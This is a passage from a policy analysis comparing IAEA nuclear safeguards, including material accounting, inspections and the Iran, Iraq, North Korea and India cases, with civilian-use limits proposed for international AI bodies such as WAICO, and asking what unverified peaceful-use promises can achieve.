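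The NPT turned this trade into a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and accepted safeguards. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and called for the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge, while Article VI committed all parties to negotiate on disarmament. Each country also gained some assurance that its neighbours were not building a bomb, a benefit that no supplier had to provide.

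The treaty also made the duty more durable. A buyer that learns to build its own reactors no longer needs the seller and might stop accepting conditions on new plants. But a comprehensive agreement stays in force as long as the state is in the NPT, even if it never imports uranium again.

The bargain is unequal, since five countries kept their weapons and choose their own inspections. The training and reactors it provides also give countries skills they could use in a weapons programme, and governments still have to weigh that risk with each new deal. The United States and Saudi Arabia announced a nuclear agreement in July 2026 that raised questions about proliferation, although the Agency called it satisfactory, according to Deccan Chronicle's *IAEA Calls US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement ‘Satisfactory’* (2026).

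### The nuclear rules beside the AI clauses

The nuclear system contains all three kinds of promise, in different documents.

| Layer | Who makes the promise | What it rules out | Kind of promise | What inspectors may check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute, Articles II and III | The Agency | Work beyond peaceful nuclear energy and safeguards | Scope limit | The Agency's own operations |
| Project agreement under Article XI | The state that receives help | Any military purpose | Assistance condition | The supplied items and what they produce |
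| INFCIRC/66 agreement on a sale | Usually the importing state | Any military purpose | Assistance condition | The listed items and what they produce |
| INFCIRC/66 agreement on a state's own plants | The state that volunteers them | Any military purpose | Peaceful-use undertaking for those plants | The listed plants and material |
| NPT and INFCIRC/153 | States without nuclear weapons | Nuclear explosives | Narrow peaceful-use undertaking | All nuclear material in peaceful activities |
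| Voluntary offer | The five nuclear-weapon states | Nothing in their military programmes | None on military use | Plants that the state chooses |

The civilian clauses for WAICO and the UN's scientific panel belong in the first row because they limit what each body does. Neither body has an equivalent of Article XI, which puts the help and the promise about its use in the same document.

WAICO's clause might even hinder checks for military use. The IAEA's Statute requires the Agency to prevent military use of its help, so its inspectors clearly have the power to look for such use. A WAICO member could object that investigating what an army did with a model is not civilian work. WAICO could reply that protecting a civilian programme is part of running it. That is probably right, but a drafter could avoid the argument by adding one sentence modelled on Article II of the IAEA's Statute.

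The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, whereas a state that gave an Agency-supplied reactor to its army would be in breach because the use was military.

The Council of Europe's convention is closer to paragraph 14, since both leave lawful military activity alone. But a state that uses paragraph 14 has to notify the Agency, agree on an arrangement and disclose how much material is involved, while a government that relies on the convention's defence exclusion does not have to tell anyone.

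None of these AI texts contains a promise like the one in the NPT, in which states give up a particular military use of a technology, wherever they got it. Such a promise might, for example, bar states from letting a model decide to launch a nuclear weapon but leave armies free to use AI for other purposes, such as supplies and translation. It would be far narrower than "civilian only", but unlike WAICO's clause, it would limit what governments themselves may do.

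## How nuclear inspectors check the promise, and how well it has worked

Most of the IAEA's checking is auditing. A government declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they can count, weigh and photograph. This works fairly well for declared material but is much less useful for detecting undeclared plants, and the Agency's worst failures have been in missing such plants.

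The books cover mainly uranium and plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Enrichment plants raise that share to about 5 per cent for most power stations and about 90 per cent for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a chemical process called reprocessing separates it from the used fuel.

### Declarations and design checks

When a comprehensive safeguards agreement takes effect, the government sends the Agency an opening list of its nuclear material, which inspectors check on site. After that, each plant keeps accounts, which a national office sends to the Agency. INFCIRC/66, the older set of rules in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, illustrates this routine. It requires operators to keep their records for at least two years and the state to report "without delay" any loss beyond what is normal for the plant. It bars inspectors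 from running the equipment or telling the staff what to do.

The government also sends the plant's design. Agency staff study the drawings to see whether they can apply safeguards there, and later walk through the building to check that it matches them. A pipe that bypasses a measuring tank, for instance, would let material leave without appearing in the accounts.

Governments originally had to send this information only about 180 days before a plant received its first nuclear material, when the plant was nearly finished. A newer rule, modified Code 3.1, requires it as soon as the government decides to build. According to the IAEA's June 2026 report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement that does not follow the newer rule.

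### How much material matters, and how soon

Inspectors cannot track every gram of nuclear material, so the Agency uses a unit called the significant quantity. The IAEA (2024) defines it as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". Each kind of material also has a timeliness goal, which is how quickly the Agency aims to detect that one significant quantity is missing. These goals roughly match the time a government would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

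| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still inside used fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The uranium figures count only the uranium-235. At 60 per cent enrichment, 25 kg of uranium-235 comes in about 42 kg of uranium.

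Critics have long considered the plutonium figure too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and a skilled designer can build one with less. A lower figure would require more inspections and more precise measurements, but measurements at the largest plants are already too imprecise for the current figure.

### Counting cans and fuel rods

Reactor fuel is easy to check because it comes in large, numbered assemblies. Carlson and colleagues explain that if inspectors can confirm the fuel is still at the reactor, they can conclude that nobody has diverted it. Inspectors must also watch for misuse of the reactor itself, since an operator could put undeclared uranium in or around the core to make undeclared plutonium.

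For larger stocks, inspectors rely on random samples. Suppose a store holds 500 cans, each containing 1 kg of plutonium. A government that wants 8 kg for a bomb empties eight cans and refills them with something of the same weight. The inspectors choose 125 cans at random and measure the radiation from each, which exposes any fake in the sample. Each fake has a 75 per cent chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all eight are left out is about 0.75⁸, or 10 per cent. By measuring a quarter of the cans, inspectors therefore have about a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one fake.

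The government could instead take 16 grams from every can. A quick radiation measurement might miss a difference that small, so inspectors also weigh some cans precisely and send samples to the Agency's laboratory near Vienna. They don't announce in advance which cans they will choose.

### The accounting formula, and a plant where it falls short

Counting does not work in plants that handle powders, liquids or gases. There the operator measures what comes in, what goes out and what is left at each stocktaking, and the accountants calculate:

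**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

A large reprocessing plant might start the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receive 8,000 kg in used fuel, ship 7,900 kg and end the year with 590 kg. Its material unaccounted for would be 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 590 = 10 kg. That is more than a significant quantity, so inspectors would need to find out whether somebody had stolen enough for a bomb.

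Probably not, because no measurement is exact. If the plant's measurements of its 8,000 kg carry an error of 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. This is a standard deviation, the typical scatter from measurement error alone, so even if nobody had taken anything, the measurements would show a gap or surplus of more than 80 kg in about a third of years.

An inspector therefore has to decide how large a gap should trigger an alarm. If the threshold is 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg, a plant with no material missing would exceed it in about one year in twenty. But a real loss of exactly 132 kg would exceed it only half the time, since measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.65 standard deviations above the threshold, a total of 3.3 standard deviations,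 or about 264 kg (33 significant quantities).

The uncertainty in the example depends on the kind of measurement error. If the 8,000 kg arrived in 400 batches of 20 kg, each with an independent error of 1 per cent, most of the errors would cancel out, leaving an uncertainty of only about 4 kg. They don't cancel if a badly calibrated tank skews every measurement in the same direction. Much of the technical effort in these plants goes into finding errors like this.

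Gaps this large have occurred. In 2003 Japanese officials disclosed that in a quarter of a century their pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than they calculated it should have, a shortfall that would have been enough for about 25 bombs. The IAEA found no sign of diversion, but the operator took years to cut the unexplained part to 59 kg, mainly by working out how much plutonium had gone into waste and how far it had overestimated the amount in the incoming fuel.

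### Why inspectors add cameras, seals and more frequent accounts

One remedy is to balance the accounts more often. If the same plant did so every month, it would check about 667 kg at a time, with an uncertainty of 6.7 kg and a detection threshold of about 22 kg. That is still nearly three significant quantities, but inspectors would learn of a large, sudden theft within weeks. Monthly accounts help less against a thief who takes two-thirds of a kilogram each month, or 8 kg in a year. If one tank were misreading everything, adding up the twelve balances would bring back the full 80 kg of uncertainty.

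Seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the material. Inspectors measure a container once and fix a numbered seal to it. Someone could still open the container, but the seal is hard to replace without leaving a trace. If it is intact at the next visit, the earlier measurement still stands. Inspectors use cameras for the same purpose at storage pools and the doors of reactor halls. The Agency calls this continuity of knowledge, and once inspectors lose it they have to measure everything again.

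A camera at the main door will not show material leaving through a duct, which is one reason inspectors check the facility's design first. A camera that loses power leaves a gap in the record even if no material was removed. Inspectors therefore combine the methods, so that a cheat has to falsify the accounts, get past the cameras and replace a seal.

Environmental samples can show what a plant has done as well as what it contains. An inspector wipes a wall or workbench with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles too small to see. Enrichment and reprocessing leave such particles behind, and removing them all from a building is very hard. A single particle of uranium enriched to 60 per cent shows that somebody has handled highly enriched uranium there, or brought in equipment that had touched it, even if the operator declared only power-station fuel.

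### The annual conclusion and the route to the Security Council

Each year the Agency's staff combine inspection results with satellite images, trade data and published research to draw a conclusion about each state. The narrower conclusion is that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. The "broader conclusion" is that all of the state's nuclear material did, meaning the Agency also found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

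The EU (2026) told the Board in June that the Agency had drawn the broader conclusion about 75 states for 2025. The Agency was still evaluating another 63 that had accepted both a comprehensive agreement and the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Some states with very little nuclear material still have an old form of agreement that suspends most checks, and the Agency no longer draws any conclusion about them. In Ukraine, it could confirm that declared material was in peaceful use but could not draw the broader conclusion, because the war kept inspectors from some of that material.

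If inspectors suspect a breach, they report it to the Director General, who informs the Board of Governors. The Board, made up of 35 member governments, can find either that a state has failed to comply with its agreement or that the Agency is "not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons. The second finding requires no proof of wrongdoing, which makes it harder for a government to benefit from keeping inspectors out. The Board can report either finding to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision.

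The governments on the Board do not always treat similar cases alike. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 and separated a little plutonium in the 1980s. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. South Korea's disclosure and later cooperation were fair reasons for leniency, but it was also a close ally of several governments on the Board.

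### Inspectors, money and visits

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. The IAEA says its visits in 2024 covered more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

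According to an undated IAEA brochure, the core group of over 275 inspectors spends more than 14,000 days a year in the field, or about 50 days each. A large reprocessing plant needs inspectors almost all the time, while inspectors may visit a hospital with a few grams of material only every few years. States with the broader conclusion get fewer routine inspections, which frees staff to work elsewhere.

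*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* sets the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million and its total resources, including voluntary contributions, at €759 million. This money funds verification as well as work on cancer treatment, farming and reactor safety. Verification has usually taken a little over a third of the regular budget, which would be around €160 million in 2026.

### Iraq and North Korea: the problem of undeclared sites

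Until 1991 the Agency concentrated on whether a state's declaration was correct. It did little to find out whether the declaration was complete.

Iraq took advantage of this. Inspectors visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings on the site and at plants elsewhere. The inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also planned to take highly enriched uranium out of the declared reactor fuel and to finish before the inspectors could raise the alarm. The Gulf War interrupted that plan.

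The Agency learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq's defeat, when the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers and defectors told them where to look. In June 1991 a team photographed Iraqi lorries hurrying away with enrichment equipment while soldiers fired warning shots. The Board found Iraq in non-compliance the following month.

Inspectors did better in North Korea in 1992, using a method that worked on declared material. The government admitted separating about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, in 1990. The Agency took samples and dated them by their americium content. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, which is removed during separation, so the amount that has built up since indicates when the separation took place. The samples contained evidence of at least three separations in different years. North Korea had therefore probably made more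 plutonium than it admitted, though the Agency could not tell from the samples how much more.

The Agency asked to visit two sites where it suspected North Korea had hidden the waste, and showed the Board American satellite photographs of them. North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the NPT. In April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production under IAEA monitoring. When the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors.

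### What the Additional Protocol added

After Iraq and North Korea, the Agency's members negotiated the Additional Protocol, and the Board approved the model text in May 1997. A state that accepts it must declare its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, centrifuge factories, every building on a nuclear site and exports of specialised equipment, as well as its nuclear material. A government hiding an enrichment plant would then also have to hide the factory that made the centrifuges and the workers who built them.

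Inspectors can also ask for access to places with no declared nuclear material, normally at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They may take environmental samples there. The state may hide commercial or military secrets from view during the visit, as long as inspectors can still settle their question. At places the state has not declared, the Agency has to explain what it wants to resolve, so inspectors cannot search the country at will.

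South Korea's 2004 disclosure is evidence that the Protocol works. It came a few months after the Protocol took effect there, while officials were preparing their first wider declaration. But the Protocol is voluntary, and governments with something to hide have the most reason to refuse or drop it.

### Iran before the attacks

Iran has had a comprehensive agreement since 1974. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the next year. The Council imposed sanctions from 2006 until a 2015 deal limited Iran's enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified, and ended inspectors' access to the workshops where it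 makes centrifuges.

Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants, so the Agency could follow the growing stock there. The Agency also had a much older dispute with Iran over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate on these places amounted to non-compliance. It also found that the Agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted.

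The same day, Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning and the Agency cancelled the visit. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

Just before the attacks, the Agency could follow Iran's declared material closely. It estimated Iran's stock of enriched uranium on 13 June at 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of this more highly enriched uranium. If all of the 440.9 kg was at 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. No other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT had ever produced and stockpiled uranium enriched to that level.

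### Iran after the attacks

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July. The one-month deadline for highly enriched uranium was approaching by then, and the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of it in a letter at the end of the month. The two sides agreed in Cairo on 9 September on steps to resume inspections. The IAEA (2025) told its Board on 19 November that inspectors had returned that autumn to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones. The next day, the Board demanded information about the uranium stock, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void.

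In February 2026 satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The Agency asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of the attacks and the threat of more. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. By June the Agency could no longer give the size, composition or location of the stock. In the months before its report, it had visited only one of the 22 declared facilities, the Bushehr power station.

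An interim peace accord between the United States and Iran in June seemed to offer inspectors a way back into Iran. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the Director General, Rafael Grossi, thought Iran could not comply with the accord without admitting inspectors. He wanted them to first check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing. But two days earlier, Iran's deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to let them in.

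Nothing had changed by 13 November, when the Agency sent its members its latest report. Iran had told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under American threats of further attacks on its nuclear sites (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Inspectors had been to Bushehr again in September. The Agency was more worried than before about the new plant at Isfahan, because it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). At the Board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

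Iran's government has a serious concern that what it tells inspectors could help someone choose targets, and the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the programme. The Agency's members have declared in resolutions that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. But Iran's agreement has no clause that lets it suspend inspections, and the Agency has tried to address the concern. For the Isfahan plant, it offered to begin by examining the design in an office in Tehran. Refusing access would also help a government keep the option of building a bomb, and without access nobody outside Iran can tell whether that is the reason.

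The Board has moved slowly. On 10 June 2026 it adopted a resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. The Board regretted that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance in twelve months. The Statute requires a report to the Security Council in such cases, but the Board said only that it stood ready to decide on the report's timing and content. Britain, France and Germany had already restored the earlier UN sanctions in September 2025 through a clause in the 2015 deal, though Iran, Russia and China dispute their right to do so.

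### Who noticed, and what happened next

Six states had been the subject of non-compliance cases before the Board returned to Iran in 2025.

| State and year of the case | How the breach came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Inspections after a lost war, with help from defectors | Inspectors dismantled the programme on the Security Council's authority |
| Romania, 1992 | A new government reported its predecessor's plutonium experiment | No penalty |
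| North Korea, 1993 | The Agency's samples, then satellite photographs | No UN sanctions until 2006, the year of its first test |
| Libya, 2004 | Libya confessed after secret talks with Britain and the United States | Libya gave up the programme |
| Iran, 2005 | An exiled opposition group | UN sanctions, then the 2015 deal |
| Syria, 2011 | Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007, and the Agency later found uranium particles there | The Security Council took no action |

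None of these cases first came to light through a gap in a declared plant's accounts. The weighing and sealing probably still helped, by pushing governments away from their declared plants. Using its declared fuel would have been much cheaper for Iraq than building a secret enrichment industry, yet it turned to that fuel only in a crisis. Secret plants take years to build and give intelligence services more to find and defectors more to report. This kind of deterrence is hard to prove, though, because there is no case to study when a government decides not to cheat.

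The Agency's record on undeclared sites is weaker and depends heavily on information from others, but it is much better when inspectors have wide access. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons before it joined the NPT in 1991, and opened its old production records to the Agency, which spent about two years checking that the nuclear material was all accounted for. In Iraq, inspectors reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded that month, partly on the claim that Iraq had such a programme, but its own search afterwards confirmed the inspectors' finding.

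Enforcement has been much less consistent than detection. The Agency cannot force a government to comply. Libya and Romania complied because their governments had already decided to. Detecting North Korea's breach was the Agency's best investigative work, but it led to no sanctions for more than a decade. The leaders who first called for safeguards in November 1945 warned that no such system would by itself be an effective guarantee against "a nation bent on aggression", as quoted by Carlson and colleagues.

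Iran is the hardest case to judge. Military action destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants, which sanctions had not done. But it also ended the inspections that had accounted for nearly all of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent. By November 2026, that material had gone unverified for 17 months. The goal is to go no longer than one month between checks.

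## What a civilian limit achieves without verification

WAICO and the UN's scientific panel both have civilian limits, and neither has inspectors. A sceptic could argue that such limits are worthless, in four steps:

1. Governments gain from using AI in their armed forces.
2. The help that an international body gives for civilian work is just as useful for military work.
3. Without inspectors, nobody outside a government can see how it uses that help.
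4. A government that can gain by breaking a promise unseen will break it.

If all four statements are true, a civilian limit changes nothing. Each is true in some cases, and the argument is much stronger against some promises than others.

Armed forces want AI, but their incentive to divert a body's civilian help depends on how much more it gives them than they could get elsewhere. An army that can already download a capable model gains little by taking one from the health ministry. It gains far more if the help includes scarce chips or training for the country's only specialists. The government has to weigh that gain against what it would lose if its donors found out.

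Whether help with civilian uses also helps military ones depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), ask how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how closely the technology is integrated into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. If the uses look alike, detecting a breach takes more monitoring. If the technology is closely integrated into both, a state may have to expose other activities to prove its compliance. A general language model has both problems, since its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is closely integrated into both sectors. A model that reads mammograms poses less of a problem, because an army would have to retrain it so heavily that it might as well start with something else.

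Even without inspectors, insiders or foreign intelligence services may expose a breach, but nobody has the job of looking for one, so it may go undiscovered for years.

The weakest of the four claims is that governments break any promise they can break undetected. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, yet most of its parties have no known weapons programme. Many of them probably never wanted one, so their record is weak evidence that the promise restrained them. But it does make it a poor assumption that every government will cheat.

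The sceptic's argument fails against a pure scope limit, which restricts only the organisation's own work. Members can police the organisation through its agenda, budget and hiring, and their own military programmes do not breach the limit. The sceptic may fairly reply that this achieves little, since the limit is easy to police only because it does not restrict members' armies. But keeping the organisation out of military work may be all that its members wanted.

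The argument is stronger against assistance conditions and peaceful-use undertakings. Canada's reactor deal with India tested an assistance condition, and the Soviet Union's germ-weapons programme tested an undertaking.

### Canada's reactor and India's 1974 test

In April 1956 Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid programme. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive's summary of the agreement, Canada would pay the external costs and provide training and experts, and India would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed. The IAEA did not open until 1957, so its inspectors had no part in the deal.

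Canada and India put off the details of the fuel supply, and by the time they settled them Canada had little bargaining power. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records the terms as a Canadian diplomat described them in confidence to US officials. Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements, and India would use them and the plutonium they produced only for peaceful purposes. India's own atomic energy commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two countries would write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, although both sides recognised that nobody could tell it apart from plutonium made with Indian fuel in the same reactor.

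The Americans responded that Canada had no safeguards at all. The Canadian diplomat privately disliked the terms too. He explained that without a deal India would have finished the reactor alone, using only Indian fuel, and that Canada feared losing prestige if the reactor then failed.

The American heavy water came with a similar pledge. Under a contract of March 1960, which the State Department (1970) quoted in a telegram to its embassy in New Delhi, India would use the water for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". The clause did not mention explosives, but American officials held that it ruled them out because the technology of a peaceful nuclear explosive is indistinguishable from that of a weapon. India considered an explosion for mining or moving earth a peaceful use. Many others took that idea seriously at the time. The United States had its own programme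 to develop nuclear explosives for digging, and Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India refused to join, promised other countries a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions.

The suppliers had several years' warning. Canadian inspectors who visited the reactor in June 1968 were worried by data suggesting that India was moving towards a nuclear device, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). In about 1970, India stopped releasing figures on its plutonium production. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, then warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). The United States also warned India in November 1970, naming the reactor.

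India also had a plant that could separate plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. Sarkar explains in *Nuclear Market Place Opens for Business, 1953–1962* that no safeguards applied to the plant because India had built it itself, though it had bought the designs from an American company.

On 18 May 1974, India set off a nuclear device more than 100 metres underground. Two hours later, its foreign secretary told the American chargé d'affaires that India was still "absolutely committed against the use of nuclear energy for military purposes", as Schneider reported in *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*. In a second cable that day, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), Schneider noted that India did not accept the American reading of the heavy-water pledge. He had also reviewed India's earlier public statements about studying peaceful explosions and found "no dissimulation".

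India had a defensible case on the wording, because a supplier cannot change a contract by announcing its own interpretation years after signing. Rubinoff (2002), in *Canada's Re-engagement with India*, writes that Canadian ministers felt betrayed even though India "had broken no agreement". But the Americans were right about the device itself. Raja Ramanna, who ran the research centre that developed it, said in 1997 that it had been a bomb.

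India's test is therefore weaker evidence for the sceptic than people often suppose. Outsiders noticed what India was doing, and India announced the result. Even tracing all the plutonium to the Canadian reactor would not have settled whether the explosion was peaceful. Inspections would have helped only alongside a clause that explicitly mentioned explosives. The IAEA began adding such clauses to its agreements after the test.

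The suppliers could also do little by then. In June 1973 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, learned that Canada would provide no more technology, fuel or heavy water for power reactors because India refused inspections. But India had already begun buying from other suppliers, according to Sarkar, and French, Swiss and West German companies were building heavy-water plants there. India went ahead with the test less than a year later.

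After the test, Canada suspended nuclear cooperation and most aid apart from food and fertiliser. A Canadian minister told parliament in 1998 that Canada ended the cooperation altogether when India declined tougher safeguards, according to openparliament.ca. The Soviet Union replaced some of the lost supplies, but sold India only technology under safeguards. The threat of these losses had not prevented the explosion. Mazer's *The Evolution of Canadian Agreements for Co-Operation in Nuclear Weapons and Technology* concluded that the test revealed "the inadequacy of moral suasion".

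### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its parties promise not to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official texts, yet it was building the largest germ-weapons programme in history. It hid much of this work inside Biopreparat, officially a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines.

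In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. A party to it can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

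A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Britain and the United States pressed Soviet leaders about it in private. In 1992, seventeen years after the convention came into force, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

This case closely fits the sceptic's argument. The Soviet armed forces wanted the weapons, the same technology could make vaccines or weapons, the programme stayed secret for years, and the government broke the convention. It is less clear whether inspectors would have caught it quickly. A fermenter for vaccines looks much like one for anthrax, and a laboratory can destroy its stock before a visit and grow more afterwards. Governments later tried to add a verification system to the convention, but the United States rejected it, partly because inspections might expose companies'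 secrets, as Wasil and colleagues report. Vaynman and Volpe describe this risk of exposure as a drawback of inspecting technology whose civilian and military uses are closely integrated.

### Antarctica, where rivals inspect one another

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 shows that states can check a peaceful-use promise without creating an inspectorate. Under Article VII, any government with a vote at the treaty's meetings may appoint its own nationals as observers. They have "complete freedom of access at any time" to every area of Antarctica, including stations, equipment, and ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading there. Governments must also give the others advance notice of their expeditions, their stations and any soldiers or military equipment they plan to bring, so observers can compare what a government announced with what they find.

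Governments have carried out these inspections since 1963, and American observers visited Soviet stations during the Cold War. The arrangement needs no central budget or staff. The governments with the most reason to suspect a station are free to visit it, and a majority of members cannot vote to stop them. Members who distrust one another might find this easier to accept than a large secretariat with its own powers.

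But Antarctica is an easy place for such a system. It has fewer than a hundred stations, no permanent population and little of immediate military value. Visits are expensive, so richer countries do most of them. Visits also work best for things that an observer can recognise. An observer can see a satellite antenna beside a research station, but cannot tell which customers receive its data or whether any of them is an army. Observers would face this problem far more often in a data centre.

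### What an unchecked promise is good for

Even an unverified promise can be enforced through domestic law. The Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to ban biological weapons within its own territory, and Britain made them a crime in 1974. Police and prosecutors can enforce such a law against companies and individuals without international inspectors. The law does much less to restrain a government that is running a weapons programme itself.

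A written limit also makes it easier to refuse a request. If a general asks a civilian AI body for help with a targeting project, an official can cite the founding agreement without accusing anyone of bad intentions. The same goes for an engineer in a health ministry whose manager asks for a military version of a donated model, if the ministry has signed a promise and told its staff about it.

A civilian limit gives whistleblowers and rival governments a standard to cite. Pasechnik's evidence showed that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. Without it, the large and unpleasant programme he revealed would have been legal, and Britain and the United States would have had a weaker basis for demanding its end. American officials valued their much vaguer pledge from India for the same reason. In August 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission's internal *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* argued that Washington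 had to raise the heavy water with India, because other countries that might build a bomb were watching how the United States reacted.

Such objections can shape what governments expect of one another if they are repeated over time. After India's test, the main exporters of nuclear technology began meeting to agree on stricter common export conditions. They might have done so without the old pledges, but they had learned from the dispute over "peaceful purposes" which words to change.

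The main danger is that a recipient's promise of civilian use falsely reassures donors, who may then hand over more than they otherwise would. Canada's cabinet approved the Indian reactor with "only perfunctory discussion", a phrase Rubinoff quotes from another historian. Officials assumed that two countries opposed to nuclear weapons would adopt similar policies, and a firm-sounding pledge fitted that assumption. In June 1974 the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that US safeguards on the heavy water had been "lousy", according to an archive's summary of the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974).

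False assurance did not cause every failure, though. American intelligence agencies missed the preparations for India's test mainly because the Nixon administration cared more about Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union. The United States had renounced germ weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so its decision to disarm did not depend on the Soviet promise.

On balance, an unchecked promise is better than none if the people relying on it know that nobody checks it. If a donor would not help a recipient that had promised nothing, an unchecked promise is a poor reason to help.

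### A speech model and a training course

Suppose a civilian AI body with functions like those Magliveras lists for WAICO, including training and open-source work, builds a speech-recognition model for a language that commercial companies have neglected. It publishes the weights and runs a three-week course that teaches twelve engineers from one member's health ministry to adapt the model to local dialects for a medical hotline. A year later, that member's army is transcribing intercepted radio calls with a copy that two of the engineers adapted using the course notes.

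The body has not broken a scope limit, because it built a medical tool and taught medical staff. It would break the limit if the army's engineers wrote to its help desk about noisy radio recordings and the staff, knowing what the recordings were, solved the problem.

An assistance condition is easier to apply to the course than to the model. The ministry applied for the course places and could have accepted the condition on the state's behalf. But the army can argue that it got the model from a public website, and that a free download is not assistance to a member state. The drafters could close that gap by extending the condition to anything the body publishes, but the member would then have accepted a restriction that does not bind the army of a neighbouring non-member, which can download the same file.

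A state whose military used AI to transcribe radio calls would break a promise to keep all AI out of military use, but not a narrower promise that no AI system would decide to fire a weapon. The narrower promise would allow the transcription even if officers later used the transcripts to choose targets.

Whichever promise applies, the body's practical position is much the same:

| | Downloadable model | Training course |
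|---|---|---|
| What the body could know | How many people downloaded it from its own site, and roughly where, but not who made further copies or what they did with them | Who attended and who employed them at the time, and where they work now if they reply |
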